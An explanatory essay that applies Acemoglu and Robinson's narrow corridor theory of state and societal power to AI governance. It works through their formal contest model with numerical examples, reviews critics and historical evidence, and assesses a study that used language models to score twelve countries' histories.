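# The Narrow Corridor and AI Governance: Can Oversight Be Strong Enough to Prevent Catastrophe and Still Answer to Society?

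## What is the narrow corridor, and why apply it to AI?

The narrow corridor is a theory of where political liberty comes from, set out by the economist Daron Acemoglu and the political scientist James Robinson in their 2019 book *The Narrow Corridor: States, Societies, and the Fate of Liberty*. They argue that people live freely only where the state is strong enough to keep order and society is organised well enough to control the state. People are at the mercy of armed neighbours and harsh custom when the state is too weak, and of their rulers when society is too weak. The corridor is the band between these two conditions, and most countries in most centuries have been outside it.

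Some writers now apply the theory to artificial intelligence. A government might need a great deal of new power to prevent an AI disaster, and it is not obvious how citizens would then keep control of that government. Acemoglu and Robinson did not write their book with AI in mind, but they treat weak government and tyranny as equally serious dangers and ask how a country can avoid both.

Their idea of liberty is broader than the right to vote. MIT News' *The permanent struggle for liberty* reports that they follow the English philosopher John Locke and start with freedom from violence and intimidation, along with the means to make one's own choices without fear of unreasonable punishment. A policeman can threaten that freedom, but so can a landlord, a clan elder or a husband.

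### Two axes and four Leviathans

*The Narrow Corridor to Liberty*, Acemoglu and Robinson's slides for a World Bank talk, opens with the Sumerian epic of Gilgamesh, a king who built a rich and secure city and then abused its citizens. Thomas Hobbes, writing in 1651, called the state "Leviathan" and thought that people should submit to it because life without it would be a war of all against all. Acemoglu and Robinson use his word for the state in each of its forms.

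Acemoglu and Robinson place countries on a diagram with two axes. The vertical axis is state capacity, the state's practical ability to gather information, enforce rules and carry out decisions. As a rough measure of how much it varies, *Weak, Despotic, or Inclusive?* (Acemoglu and Robinson, 2022) reports that governments in western and northern Europe collect close to 50 per cent of national income in tax, while many in sub-Saharan Africa collect less than 10 per cent.

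The horizontal axis is societal power, the ability of people outside the state to organise, contest its decisions and make it change course. The slides give a modest example from the English village of Swallowfield, where some inhabitants wrote themselves a constitution in December 1596. They agreed to meet every month, to hear each man in turn without interruption, and to keep one book for the Queen's business and another for the church and the poor. None of them earned enough to be among the village's 11 taxpayers on the 1594 roll. People like them also served as jurors, constables and overseers of the poor, so the villagers who ran the local state also kept watch on it.

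The 2019 book distinguishes four kinds of state.

| Type | State capacity | Societal power | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Despotic Leviathan | High | Low | China |
| Absent Leviathan | Low | High compared with the state's | Lebanon |
| Paper Leviathan | Low | Low | Colombia |
| Shackled Leviathan | High | High | United States |

Under a Despotic Leviathan, the state can act and nobody outside it can stop it. Under an Absent Leviathan, society dominates the state. Robinson gave Yemen and Lebanon as examples in an interview with Nick Spencer for *Prospect* magazine. A Paper Leviathan has ministries, laws and elections but can enforce little and answers to few. Acemoglu and Robinson find Paper Leviathans across much of Latin America and Africa, and they trace them to elites who keep the state weak because they fear what an organised public would do.

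Only the Shackled Leviathan lies in the corridor, and the authors do not claim that its examples are comfortable there. Acemoglu told Harvard Political Review in *The Narrow Corridor to Liberty* that the United States had never been comfortably in the corridor, partly because its Constitution empowered slave owners and left too much to the individual states.

### The cage of norms

Acemoglu and Robinson object to the Absent Leviathan because of the "cage of norms", their name for custom that restricts people where the state is absent. Communities without a state still have to settle quarrels and prevent killing, and they do it with shared rules about who may do what. Advisor Perspectives' *What is Good Government, and Why Is It So Rare and Precious?* (2020) quotes a passage from the book which explains that these rules, though useful, also confine the people who live by them.

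The Tiv of Nigeria are the authors' main case. The Tiv distrusted anyone who rose above the rest, and from time to time they used accusations of witchcraft to cut powerful men down. This kept would-be kings from taking power, but it also prevented any authority that might have protected the accused. The authors call the underlying fear a "slippery slope." People refuse even a little hierarchy because they expect one group to use it to dominate everyone else. The fear is reasonable where people have no way to control a ruler once he is in place.

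Robinson says caste is why India, which has a history of assemblies reaching back to the time of the Buddha, did not develop as western Europe did. Even a critical reviewer for the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, grants that the cage of norms is probably among the most serious arguments against anarchy. Because norms can cage people, a stronger state can make them freer. In India and the American South, the state often had to break such customs.

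### The Red Queen and the shape of the corridor

Acemoglu and Robinson call the race between state and society the Red Queen effect, after the scene in Lewis Carroll's *Through the Looking-Glass* where the Red Queen and Alice run as fast as they can and stay where they are. Each side has to keep growing because the other does. If citizens stop organising while the government gains new powers, a Shackled Leviathan can become a despotic one. A government that stops building its abilities can no longer protect people from one another or meet their new demands.

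Acemoglu and Robinson claim that the state becomes most capable where society keeps pace with it and contests it, whereas Samuel Huntington and others held that strong states arise when a leader or group crushes its rivals. *The Emergence of Weak, Despotic and Inclusive States* (Acemoglu and Robinson, 2017) models state and society as rivals who each decide how much to invest in their own strength. A side that has fallen far behind stops investing because it has little chance of winning. The stronger side then invests less too, since it no longer needs more strength to stay ahead. When the two are evenly matched, both have reason to keep investing, and both end up stronger.

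The same reasoning explains why the corridor is narrow. Outside it, whichever is stronger, the state or society, keeps gaining on the other. Acemoglu told MIT News that the longer a despotic state lasts, the more it weakens society and the harder its hierarchy is to change. For that reason, he thought hopes of a smooth Chinese transition to democracy were misplaced after 2,500 years of despotism.

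The corridor also widens as both powers grow. This may be because the first steps in building any kind of capacity cost the most, as the 2022 article assumes. Britain could not run an effective excise tax until it had trained, paid and supervised officers around the country, but extending the system after that was cheaper. Associations and unions face similar starting costs. When both sides are weak, a small lag can therefore be enough to make one give up. Once both are past the expensive stage, the one behind can catch up at lower cost, so the gap between them can grow larger without upsetting the balance.

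The corridor's width also depends on a country's circumstances. Relying on forced labour, for example, narrows it. The authors think that the United States and many other Western countries have a wider corridor than Germany had in the 1920s, because their economies are diversified and they have no landed class hostile to democracy. They add that even a wide corridor does not protect a country once state and society each treat the other's gain as their own loss.

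### Why a constitution is not enough

Acemoglu and Robinson deny that a country enters the corridor by writing good rules. Acemoglu told MIT News that liberty does not come from "clever institutional design" but from people mobilising, defending their freedoms and setting limits on those who govern them. The slides illustrate this with the next part of the Gilgamesh story. The citizens of Uruk beg the gods for help, and the gods create Enkidu, a man as strong as the king, to hold the king in check. This is an early version of checks and balances, but Acemoglu and Robinson ask who will control Enkidu.

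They read American history in the same way. They call the Constitution a "Faustian bargain" by which the Federalists, who drafted and promoted it, limited both absolute power and popular power. It left a federal government unable to protect enslaved people and, later, their descendants. The Bill of Rights came out of a struggle between elites and ordinary people, and later rights came after the Civil War and through the civil rights and women's movements. Some of these gains can be lost. Robinson similarly argues that an election in Congo or Sierra Leone does not by itself create a Shackled Leviathan.

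Formal institutions also matter. Acemoglu and Robinson say that societal power has to become institutional if it is to last, and their advice for the present includes new institutions to check a larger and more complex state. *Populism and the 'Narrow Corridor' of Liberty and Justice* (Miller and Zissimos, 2022) gives formal checks more weight, crediting American institutions with keeping the country in the corridor when Donald Trump tried to stay in office after losing the 2020 election. The two accounts differ partly in emphasis, since a court can stop a president only if enough people insist that he obey it, and those people need a court to rally behind.

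### The AI problem

AI enters this picture because of the fear of an AI catastrophe, meaning mass harm caused by the misuse of AI or by AI systems that people no longer control. To prevent one, a government would have to know which companies are training the most capable models and with what computing power. It would need staff able to go into those companies, examine a model and recognise a dangerous one. It would also have to be able to order a halt and enforce it despite a rich company's good lawyers and pressure from rival countries. These abilities are all forms of state capacity, and a state that has the laws without the staff is a Paper Leviathan.

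If a government can do all this, its officials know what the most powerful AI systems can do and decide who may use them. They could exempt their own security services, use an inspection to threaten a company that had offended them, or turn AI on the population. *AGI, Governments, and Free Societies* (Bullock, Hammond and Krier, 2025) uses the corridor to describe this danger. It argues that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds skilled people across nearly all cognitive tasks, could push a country out of the corridor in either direction.

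On the despotic side, they expect AGI to make surveillance and control far more effective and to automate decisions that now depend on an official's judgement. An official can refuse an order, delay it or tell a journalist about it, so automation could remove checks on power that exist even where no constitution provides for them. Robinson, who co-developed the corridor theory, expressed an earlier form of this worry when he told Spencer that China was building an "Orwellian machine". He was referring to the social credit system, which scores citizens' behaviour and rewards or punishes them for it.

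On the absent side, Bullock and colleagues expect powerful AI to spread to private groups until governments can no longer govern them and lose legitimacy. They note that since 2012 the computing power a language model needs to reach a given level of performance has halved about every eight months. If that continued for four years, the requirement would fall to one sixty-fourth, and a much smaller group could afford a capability that only a frontier developer (a company that trains the most capable general-purpose models) can afford today.

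Owning the technology does not make a state capable either. Bullock and colleagues describe a field evaluation of a government system for detecting tax fraud. The model correctly identified fraudulent firms, and inspectors confirmed that the firms did not exist, but the tax department had no clear procedure for acting on the warnings and followed up slowly and inconsistently.

These arguments rest on an analogy and concern systems that did not exist when the three wrote. AI also fits awkwardly on a diagram with two axes, because a frontier developer is neither the state nor "society" in Acemoglu and Robinson's sense, which covers people outside the elite. Dixit (2021), in *Somewhere in the Middle You Can Survive*, had already asked them to break down both categories, and his is one of several objections to the theory.

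The theory sets no fixed ceiling on state power. The economist Friedrich Hayek feared in the 1940s that the welfare state would lead step by step to serfdom, but Acemoglu and Robinson think he was wrong because he overlooked the Red Queen. In Sweden in the 1930s, a coalition of workers and farmers, later joined by part of the business world, enlarged the state and tightened society's control over it at the same time. To keep the state easier to control, the Swedes did much of their redistribution through wages. Economists regard this as less efficient than taxes and transfers, but it left the state with less to administer and so made it easier to watch. For AI, the equivalent question is which form of oversight would be enough to stop a catastrophe while requiring the least public trust.

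The authors' definition of liberty draws on the philosopher Philip Pettit's idea of dominance, which means living exposed to a harm that someone else can impose at will. By that definition, a state that could turn AI on its citizens without anyone being able to stop it would already have made them less free, even if it never did so.

Society has not been doing well in its race with the state. *Retooling to help democracy revive* (Dizikes, 2026) summarises the US figures in Acemoglu's 2026 book, *What Happened to Liberal Democracy?* Middle-class incomes grew by 2.5 per cent a year in the three decades after the Second World War but by about 0.5 per cent a year in recent decades, while the share of national income going to the top 1 per cent has roughly doubled to nearly 20 per cent. Acemoglu thinks this has alienated many working people from the institutions that support democracy, and he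 names AI among the things that now complicate matters further. People who have given up on public institutions are less likely to defend a court or a newspaper against an overreaching government, and less likely to accept a new agency's authority over what they, or the companies whose products they use, may do with AI.

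## How does the formal model produce three kinds of state?

Acemoglu and Robinson modeled the Red Queen race as a two-player game in their 2017 working paper and published a revised version in 2022. The players are society and the elite that controls the state, and the equations determine where the two end up. The possible outcomes are labeled despotic, weak and inclusive. In the lecture slides *Political Economy of Weak States*, Acemoglu (2017) matched them to the Despotic, Absent and Shackled Leviathan.

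### Strength, decay and a contest

Call the state's strength s and society's strength x. Each lies between 0 and 1, and each changes in the same way:

new strength = old strength + investment − δ

The constant δ represents decay. A tax office loses trained staff and a union loses members, so each side has to invest δ to maintain its strength.

The two sides then contest the country's income, which the simplest version of the model fixes at 1. The elite wins if

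s ≥ x + σ

where σ stands for luck. It is a random number, most often close to zero and as likely to favour one side as the other. If H is its probability distribution, the elite wins with probability H(s − x) and society wins with probability H(x − s). The winner takes everything. Acemoglu and Robinson add that nothing in their results depends on an actual fight, since the two sides could just as well divide the income according to their chances of winning.

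Investment costs less for a side that is already strong. The cost rises with the amount invested, and a side whose strength is below a threshold, γ, also pays a surcharge equal to its shortfall times its investment. If γ is 0.4, a side with strength 0.1 pays an extra 0.3 for each unit it invests, while a side above 0.4 pays nothing extra.

### Why the side that is behind gives up

In the basic version both players are short-sighted. Each generation cares only about the contest in its own time, so it invests until the last unit of strength costs as much as it adds to the chance of winning:

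h(s − x) = marginal cost of investing + max(γ − own strength, 0)

Here h is the bell-shaped density of luck, and H is its distribution function. The density is highest when s and x are equal. A little more strength changes the result only if the two sides would otherwise have been almost tied, which happens more often when they are similar in strength. When a government faces a scattered opposition, it gains little from another thousand police officers, and the opposition gains little from another thousand members, because the government would have won anyway.

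Economists call this the discouragement effect. Acemoglu and Robinson took it from Christopher Harris and John Vickers, who studied races between competitors in the 1980s, and they cite laboratory contests and research on innovation as evidence for it. That evidence concerns people in experiments and firms, and is not direct evidence about states. The effect does not depend on the exact formula for the contest. In the 2022 article, Acemoglu and Robinson show that incentives are also strongest between near equals when the chance of winning depends on the ratio of the two strengths rather than the difference.

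Because the curve h is symmetric, a wide gap leaves the leader and the laggard with the same small gain from investing. The surcharge raises the cost for a laggard below its threshold, so the laggard's investment falls below decay first. Without the surcharge, the side with lower costs could always recover from zero, and one of the two lopsided outcomes would disappear.

### Three resting points, and a missing fourth

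A resting point is a pair of strengths at which neither side moves. Acemoglu and Robinson prove that under their assumptions three of these are stable, meaning that a country nudged slightly away returns:

- x = 1 and s = 1, the Shackled Leviathan
- x = 0 and s somewhere between γ and 1, the Despotic Leviathan
- s = 0 and x somewhere between γ and 1, the Absent Leviathan

The three-state result depends heavily on the model's assumptions. One requires that a state and society of equal strength have enough reason to keep building their strength, and another that a side facing the largest possible gap has no reason to build at all. Acemoglu and Robinson say these conditions pick out the range of cases they find most interesting. If the first fails, the shackled resting point does not exist and only the other two are left.

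The theory's fourth type of state, the Paper Leviathan, has no resting point in this model either. When both sides are at zero, they are evenly matched, so the elite would gain from investing and the country would not stay there. The Paper Leviathan therefore needs an explanation from outside the model. Acemoglu and Robinson's explanation is that elites fear an organised public, but this assumes an elite that looks ahead, and the elite in the basic version does not.

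In the basic model, the shackled region always lies between the other two, yet many pre-modern societies moved straight between despotism and statelessness. The 2017 paper includes a variant in which the surcharge depends on how weak a side is compared with its rival. When both sides are near zero strength, any small gap between them then widens by itself, so a country that starts with very little state or societal strength ends up despotic or stateless. Only countries that have already built some of both can reach the shackled outcome.

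### An illustrative example

Acemoglu and Robinson simulate the 2017 model with particular numbers, and a reader can trace a country's path through it with a calculator. The runs below use their numbers, but the starting points are invented for illustration.

Luck has the density h = ½(1 + cos(π × gap)), which is 1 for equals, 0.65 at a gap of 0.4 and 0.21 at a gap of 0.7. Investing an amount i costs society 3.25i² and the state 3i². The thresholds are 0.35 for society and 0.4 for the state, and δ is 0.1. The growth rates follow:

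growth of x = max{[h − max(0.35 − x, 0)] / 6.5, 0} − 0.1

growth of s = max{[h − max(0.4 − s, 0)] / 6, 0} − 0.1

If society and the state both start at 0.5, the gap between them is zero, so h is 1. Society invests 1/6.5, or 0.154, and the state invests 1/6, or 0.167. Both investments exceed decay, so both sides grow until each reaches 1.

If society starts at 0.2 and the state at 0.6, h is 0.65 at that gap, and society also faces a surcharge of 0.15. Society invests 0.078, which is less than decay, so it shrinks. The state invests 0.109 and grows a little at first, but as the gap widens its incentive to invest weakens and it shrinks too. Society falls to zero and the state settles at 0.44, less than half of what it would have reached against an equally strong society. If the starting positions are reversed, the state disappears and society settles at 0.40.

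A sudden gain in state strength can therefore help one country and ruin another. If the state in the last case gains 0.3, a country heading for statelessness starts from 0.6 and 0.5 and becomes shackled. A country with society at 0.2 and the state at 0.3 would otherwise have become shackled, but the same gain turns it into the despotic case above. War is Acemoglu and Robinson's main example of such a gain. They disagree with the sociologist Charles Tilly's view that war makes states, and argue that its effect depends on the balance between state and society at the time.

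The historical cases are Switzerland, Prussia and Montenegro. The Habsburg threat pushed the Swiss cantons, which already had strong assemblies, into a common confederation. In Brandenburg-Prussia, after the Thirty Years War, the ruler known as the Great Elector persuaded the representative Estates in 1653 to grant him 530,000 thalers over six years and the right to collect the money himself. He used the money to start building a bureaucracy. He later taxed without the Estates' consent, took away their militias and had leading opponents arrested. In Montenegro, continual war with the Ottomans was not enough to create a state. Several clans revolted when Prince Danilo tried to raise taxes in 1853, and a clansman assassinated him in 1860.

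Acemoglu and Robinson also estimate that by 1860 Switzerland was collecting about 10 per cent of national income in tax, compared with Prussia's 5 per cent, as their model predicts. The Swiss figure is uncertain because recorded federal taxes were only about 1.8 per cent of national income, and Acemoglu and Robinson infer the rest from the ratio of local to federal taxes in data that begin in 1965.

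### Cutting the state's costs

AI could make it much cheaper for a government to read documents, listen to calls and track people. Suppose that, in the example, this cuts the state's cost of building strength by two-thirds, from 3i² to i², while society's cost stays the same. The assumption is crude, since monitoring is only one part of state capacity and a real saving would probably be uneven.

| Start (society, state) | State's cost | End (society, state) | Outcome |
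|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5, 0.5 | 3i² | 1, 1 | Shackled |
| 0.2, 0.6 | 3i² | 0, 0.44 | Despotic |
| 0.6, 0.2 | 3i² | 0.40, 0 | Absent |
| 0.5, 0.5 | i² | 0, 0.70 | Despotic |
| 0.7, 0.7 | i² | 1, 1 | Shackled |

The evenly matched country that started at 0.5 is now despotic. Its state reaches full strength in about 1.6 units of time instead of more than seven, and society climbs only from 0.50 to 0.54 in that time. Once the state is at 1, a society below about 0.6 doesn't have enough reason to continue, so it gives up. The country that started at 0.7 still becomes shackled, because its society is already above 0.6 when the state reaches full strength. Evenly matched countries now need a starting strength of about 0.55 to become shackled. Before the cost cut, even a country that started at 0.2 on both sides did.

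So the shackled outcome survives as a resting point, but far fewer countries reach it. The effect of the state's lower cost depends on society's cost. If society's cost also falls by two-thirds, the country that started at 0.5 becomes shackled again. But if society's cost of organising rose by about half, from 3.25i² to more than 5i², a society at full strength would no longer find it worthwhile to maintain that strength, and the shackled resting point itself would vanish. Surveillance that frightens people away from meetings would push in that direction even if it did not lower the state's own cost.

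The good result has a further weakness. Both strengths are capped at 1, and after the cost cut the country that started at 0.7 survives only because its state reaches the cap and stops growing while society catches up. If strength could grow without limit, the side with lower costs would keep pulling ahead until the other gave up. Even the small difference in the original costs, 3 against 3.25, would eventually lead to this. Acemoglu and Robinson need some upper limit to keep the math manageable, and a limit may be realistic for the administrative technologies of the past. It is harder to defend for AI, whose main effect on the state may be to raise the limit.

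### Patience

The results above assume that players do not look ahead. Acemoglu and Robinson also solve the model for players who care about the future, and if the players are patient enough, only the shackled outcome remains. A defeated society or state gets nothing, so it would accept a period of very high spending to get past its threshold and back into the contest.

Despotism therefore lasts in this model only because people are extremely impatient. In the 2017 simulation, the short-sighted results hold exactly for discount rates above 60 per unit of time, and the results are very different at a rate of 30. Strength decays by only 0.1 in the same unit. A player with a discount rate of 60 ignores almost everything beyond a small fraction of that unit, which is too soon for the effects of building or neglecting strength to show. Acemoglu and Robinson defend impatience by pointing out that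 ruling families die out, rulers are killed in war and rivals conquer whole states. These are good reasons for some impatience, but hardly for this much. A better reason may be that society is made up of many people. A protester risks jail this year, while most of the benefit goes to people who have not yet been born.

### Technology as a choice

In the contest model, the costs of building strength are set from outside, and the two sides react when the state's cost falls. *Nobel Lecture* (Acemoglu, 2025), an article based on his December 2024 lecture in Stockholm, instead treats technology as something societies choose. Acemoglu organises the argument around a utility-technology possibilities frontier, which shows the ways a society could distribute resources among its members, both with the technology it has and with other technologies it could develop. Institutions, market structures, norms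 and ideologies influence which point on the frontier a society reaches and how the frontier itself shifts.

Earlier in the lecture, Acemoglu describes the cycle he and his co-authors have used to explain why institutions last. Political institutions give some people, such as a monarch or a majority of voters, power by law. The distribution of resources gives others power in practice, because it affects who is organised, who can sway legislators and who can threaten violence. Together these two kinds of power determine the economic rules. Those rules determine who has resources in the next period, so a group that is ahead can use its position to stay ahead.

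If technology belongs in this cycle, the existing balance of power helps explain the cost cut in the example. The people who already hold power have the most influence over whether engineers build tools for watching citizens or tools that help citizens watch officials, and that choice changes the costs in the next round. A state slightly ahead of society could fund tools for watching citizens and move further ahead. The basic contest model cannot represent this because each side's costs depend only on its own investment and strength. The 2017 variant comes closer because a side's costs fall when its rival is weak, but the formula is fixed in advance and nobody in the model chooses which tools to build.

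Acemoglu argues that small differences between countries can have larger effects during disruption. He draws parallels between European colonialism, the spread of industrial technology in the nineteenth century and present decisions about AI. The example above shows the same pattern. Two countries that start evenly matched at 0.5 and 0.6 both become shackled at the old costs, but end at opposite extremes after the cost cut.

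### Populism, companies and rivals

Populism tests how much the two-sided contest can describe. Miller and Zissimos apply the corridor to populism and credit American institutions with keeping the country inside it after the 2020 election. The diagram could show that episode as a push towards despotism too small to move the country out of the shackled region. But the contest includes only the total strength of each side, not courts or election officials. To represent an institution that still works when its own side is losing, the model would need a new element, perhaps a cap on how much the winner can take. The loser would then keep part of the income and have less reason to give up, although both sides would also have less to fight over.

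The model also has no separate player for companies. In the 2017 paper the second player represents ordinary citizens, but Acemoglu and Robinson also allow it to include local elites or any other group without direct control of the state. On that definition a frontier developer is part of society, and its lobbyists and data centres add to societal power. A country could then appear to be moving towards the middle of the diagram, or out through the stateless side, while its citizens were no better able to organise. Such a company fits more easily into Acemoglu's account of power in practice, where the question is which groups can sway legislators and each group need not be placed on one of two sides.

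The model includes foreign rivals only as a one-time boost to the state's starting strength. In an international AI race, a rival's progress would give the government a continuing reason to build, whatever its own citizens did. A despotic state in the model relaxes once it has beaten society, and its strength falls to 0.44 or 0.70. With a foreign rival it would have no such reason to relax, and the claim that shackled states end up the strongest might then fail.

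The model also leaves out delays in responding, which is probably its most serious omission for AI. The players see each other's strength at every moment and respond at once. Even so, society's strength in the example can never grow by more than 0.054 per unit of time, while the strength of the state with cheap monitoring can grow by 0.4. A real legislature or citizens' group would first have to notice the change, agree on what it meant and raise money, while the gap kept growing. The model also has no event that destroys the income both sides are fighting over, so it can't be used to weigh the risk of a state that is too powerful against the risk of an AI catastrophe that a stronger state might have prevented.

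## Does the theory survive its critics and the data?

The book shares some of the formal model's gaps, and reviewers have noticed them. In his 2021 review for the *Journal of Economic Literature*, Dixit praised the size of the theme and the range of history behind it, but he thought Acemoglu and Robinson had left many questions open. He wanted them to study the conflicts within the state and within society, and to address the historical examples that count against their theory.

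### What counts as state, and what counts as society

The American South shows why Dixit's first request matters. After the Civil War, white southerners organised effectively to terrorise Black southerners and keep them from voting. On a diagram with a single axis for society, their strength counts as societal power, while the federal troops and courts that sometimes opposed them count as state power. Someone who saw only the totals for society and the state could not tell whether liberty had increased.

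Acemoglu and Robinson know this history, and their concept of the cage of norms is a good answer to the charge that they romanticise society. But it doesn't help place a country on the diagram, because it gives no rule for counting a group whose power comes from holding another group down.

A reviewer for the Independent Institute, a libertarian think tank, objects from the other direction, arguing that the book equates statelessness with lawlessness and ignores decades of research on communities that govern themselves without a state or stifling customs. Any such community compares poorly with a true Shackled Leviathan, so the reviewer would instead judge it against the alternatives its members could actually have had. For many of them, the alternative was a predatory ruler.

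### Fukuyama on the order of institutions

Francis Fukuyama, a political scientist at Stanford, agrees that good government needs both strength and accountability, but he thinks the order in which a country acquires them matters. In *The Origins of Political Order* (2011) and *Political Order and Political Decay* (2014), he distinguishes between a capable state, the rule of law and accountability to the public. Prussia built a professional civil service before ordinary people had much say in government, so politicians who later needed votes could not easily reward supporters with its jobs. In the United States, most white men could vote before the federal government had a professional civil service. Parties paid their supporters with government jobs, and reformers starting in the 1880s took decades to replace this practice with hiring on merit.

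Acemoglu and Robinson look at the same Prussia and see a ruler who used his head start to crush the Estates. Both readings can be true, since Fukuyama is judging the quality of the administration, while Acemoglu and Robinson are judging the freedom of the people under it. But they lead to different advice. A follower of Fukuyama might staff an AI agency with experts, shield it from politicians and postpone wider public control until the agency works well. In Acemoglu and Robinson's model, this delay is dangerous because a public that has fallen far behind the state may stop trying to catch up. Neither theory specifies how long a delay would be safe.

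### War, foreign weapons and dictators

Another objection is that the theory focuses on causes inside each country. Ibrahim Ozturk, in *The Economist versus Acemoglu* (2026), defends much of Acemoglu's work but warns that his institutional categories become after-the-fact labels if they give too little weight to empire, war and foreign intervention. Acemoglu and Robinson do include war, but they model it as a single shock. A colonial government that stays for 80 years, or a foreign supplier that keeps arming a dictator, is harder to model that way.

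The best statistical evidence on this point concerns weapons. In *Jumping the Gun*, Hariri and Wingender (2022) tracked 29 repressive military technologies, including the breech-loading rifle, the machine gun and the combat helicopter, and found that they spread from western Europe and the United States faster than economic development did. Using data on all independent countries from 1820 to 2010, they also found that this rapid spread held back democratisation. Governments could import the means of putting down a revolt before their citizens had the incomes and education that usually help people demand a say in government.

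A simple correlation could mislead here, since a government that fears a revolt may buy more weapons. Hariri and Wingender therefore used an instrumental variable, which predicts how much of this technology a country had from something other than its own politics. Their conclusion depends on how they weighted the 29 technologies, whether a few countries or decades drive the result, and whether the instrument is strong and independent enough. *A Comment on Jumping The Gun* (2023), a replication, was designed to check these points.

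Wingender told Scientia, a science outlet, that cheap and effective arms let modern autocrats protect themselves with less money and fewer loyal men. They therefore have less need to build an effective bureaucracy, or to offer representation in return for taxes and conscripts. This fits Acemoglu and Robinson's claim that a state without a serious challenger stops developing. It also supports Dixit, because such a state is strong against crowds but weak at collecting taxes, a difference that a single score for "state capacity" would hide.

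The study tests only part of the corridor theory. It measures transitions to democracy, not whether an organised society makes the state more capable in return. Even so, it is direct historical evidence for the danger in the last section's example, where it became easier for the state to control society but no easier for society to control the state.

### Hindsight and China

The Economist's *The world’s most influential economist is oddly unconvincing* (2026) collects several older complaints about *Why Nations Fail*, Acemoglu and Robinson's 2012 book on why some countries are rich. Tyler Cowen, an economist at George Mason University, noted that changes in institutions seem to come only from earlier changes in institutions, so the explanation has no starting point. Duncan Green of the London School of Economics argued that the framework works mainly in hindsight. Acemoglu replied that understanding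 how institutions change requires looking at the particular institutions and events that came before, and he denied that this is a tautology.

He is right that a chain of causes is not circular. The corridor theory has a different weakness: nobody has measured where the corridor's edges are. A historian can therefore say that a country was near the edge if it fell into despotism, or that the corridor was wide there if it survived a crisis. Acemoglu and Robinson may well be correct that Germany had a narrower corridor in the 1920s than western countries have today, but they made that claim knowing that German democracy collapsed in the 1930s.

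The formal model makes one falsifiable prediction, that the same shock strengthens one country and ruins another depending on the balance of power between state and society beforehand. To test it, researchers would have to score that balance in many countries just before a war or crisis, using coders who did not know what followed, and then compare the outcomes.

China is the hardest case. Fukuyama complained in 2012 that *Why Nations Fail* dismissed a country that had grown very fast under institutions that could plausibly be called extractive, meaning that a small elite uses them to take from everyone else. Acemoglu answers that two chapters deal partly or mostly with China. Ozturk adds that the theory never ruled out growth under such regimes, which can direct credit, import technology and hold down consumption to catch up. The theory's stronger claim is that widely shared prosperity based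 on innovation is hard to sustain where power is concentrated, and Ozturk calls China an unresolved test of that claim. But the theory gives no date by which growth should falter, so the test can stay unresolved indefinitely.

*The Narrow Corridor* is about liberty, so China's wealth does not directly contradict it. The book's claim about state capacity is more vulnerable. If states become most capable when society contests them, China's state, which has gone largely uncontested for so long, should be lagging. A defender could point to what the Chinese government does badly, or say that foreign rivalry pushes it to keep building capacity. Both replies are reasonable, but accepting the second means giving up the idea that pressure from society makes states strong.

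### Twelve countries scored by language models

Acemoglu and Robinson describe national histories as paths through their diagram, but they do not plot any from data. Songhori (2026), in *Mapping the Narrow Corridor with Large Language Models*, tried to plot them using four models, one each from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Alibaba. For each decade of a country's history, the model first listed the events and trends that had strengthened or weakened state and society. It then scored state and society from 0 to 10 on a fixed scale. A state at 0 to 2 has collapsed or never existed, and a society at 9 to 10 checks the state everywhere. The model also saw its scores for earlier decades, which made the path smoother but could carry an early mistake forward. The study took about 1,600 model calls and cost roughly $15.

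Most countries ended where Songhori expected. Britain stayed in the corridor throughout. Iran left it for despotism after its 1979 revolution, as China did after its 1949 revolution. Chile left with the 1973 coup and moved back after its return to democracy in 1990. In each country, the largest single move was a rupture that strengthened the state, such as the American Civil War, rather than a result of steady competition between state and society.

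These matches are weaker evidence than they look, because the models can draw on the book itself. The scoring prompt describes the task as placing a country in Acemoglu and Robinson's diagram. Songhori prints only one full example, Britain from 1829 to 1838, and there the model's list of events ends with a note that Acemoglu and Robinson use this period as a case of movement within the corridor. The model may be repeating their judgement when it then scores Britain as balanced.

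Songhori also compared the scores with V-Dem, which combines many country experts' ratings into indices of political life. The comparison uses a rank correlation, which is 1 when two series rise and fall in the same order and 0 when they are unrelated. Two series that both drift upwards for 200 years will correlate even if they have nothing to do with each other, so Songhori added a harder test that compares changes from one decade to the next. The table gives the V-Dem comparison for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8. Its last column shows how closely the changes matched across all four models, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce.

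| Country | Expected type | Society, match with V-Dem (levels / changes) | State, match with V-Dem (levels / changes) | Agreement between models (society / state) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iran | Despotic | 0.45 / 0.60 | 0.42 / 0.13 | 0.77 / 0.78 |
| China | Despotic | 0.89 / 0.66 | 0.74 / 0.24 | 0.56 / 0.56 |
| France | Shackled | 0.87 / 0.40 | 0.20 / 0.04 | 0.72 / 0.56 |
| United Kingdom | Shackled | 0.70 / 0.21 | 0.13 / 0.07 | 0.56 / 0.63 |
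| United States | Shackled | −0.10 / 0.26 | 0.84 / 0.15 | 0.47 / 0.62 |
| India | Shackled | 0.31 / 0.05 | 0.41 / 0.54 | 0.47 / 0.16 |
| Chile | Leaves and returns | 0.74 / 0.17 | 0.18 / 0.42 | 0.83 / 0.57 |
| Colombia | Paper | 0.46 / 0.51 | 0.79 / 0.41 | 0.54 / 0.53 |
| Lebanon | Paper | −0.20 / 0.24 | −0.39 / −0.33 | 0.34 / 0.71 |
| Zambia | Paper | 0.75 / 0.79 | 0.03 / −0.23 | 0.61 / 0.82 |
| DR Congo | Absent | 0.46 / −0.30 | 0.52 / −0.21 | 0.51 / 0.77 |
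| Somalia | Absent | 0.56 / 0.76 | 0.97 / 0.79 | 0.56 / 0.83 |

For society, the median correlation with the experts is 0.51 for levels and 0.33 for changes. For the state, it falls from about 0.4 for levels to 0.14 for changes, so agreement nearly disappears on changes, the harder test. The highest correlation, Somalia's 0.79, is based on only six periods.

Songhori's explanation for the disagreement is that the V-Dem measure used for the state covers only authority over territory. It rates even Iran in the 1880s near the top, while the models score Iran in that period as a weak state still building its administration. This is sensible, and the models' scores may be more accurate, but it leaves the state scores without any outside check. Even if the two agreed, that would be weak evidence that the models' scores are accurate because, as Songhori says, V-Dem's ratings are almost certainly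 in the models' training data.

Songhori's paper reports agreement between models inconsistently. The text gives an overall figure of 0.70 for society, but the results table gives 0.66. Researchers usually treat 0.67 to 0.8 as good enough for tentative conclusions, so the society scores pass only if 0.70 is correct. Songhori's remark that the models agree slightly more on society than on the state, where the figure is 0.68, also depends on the 0.70 figure. The text names the United States as the country with the least agreement, although Lebanon is lower on society and India is far lower on the state. The paper also describes the Congolese state as strong under Mobutu and then collapsing around independence in 1960, but Mobutu's long rule began in 1965.

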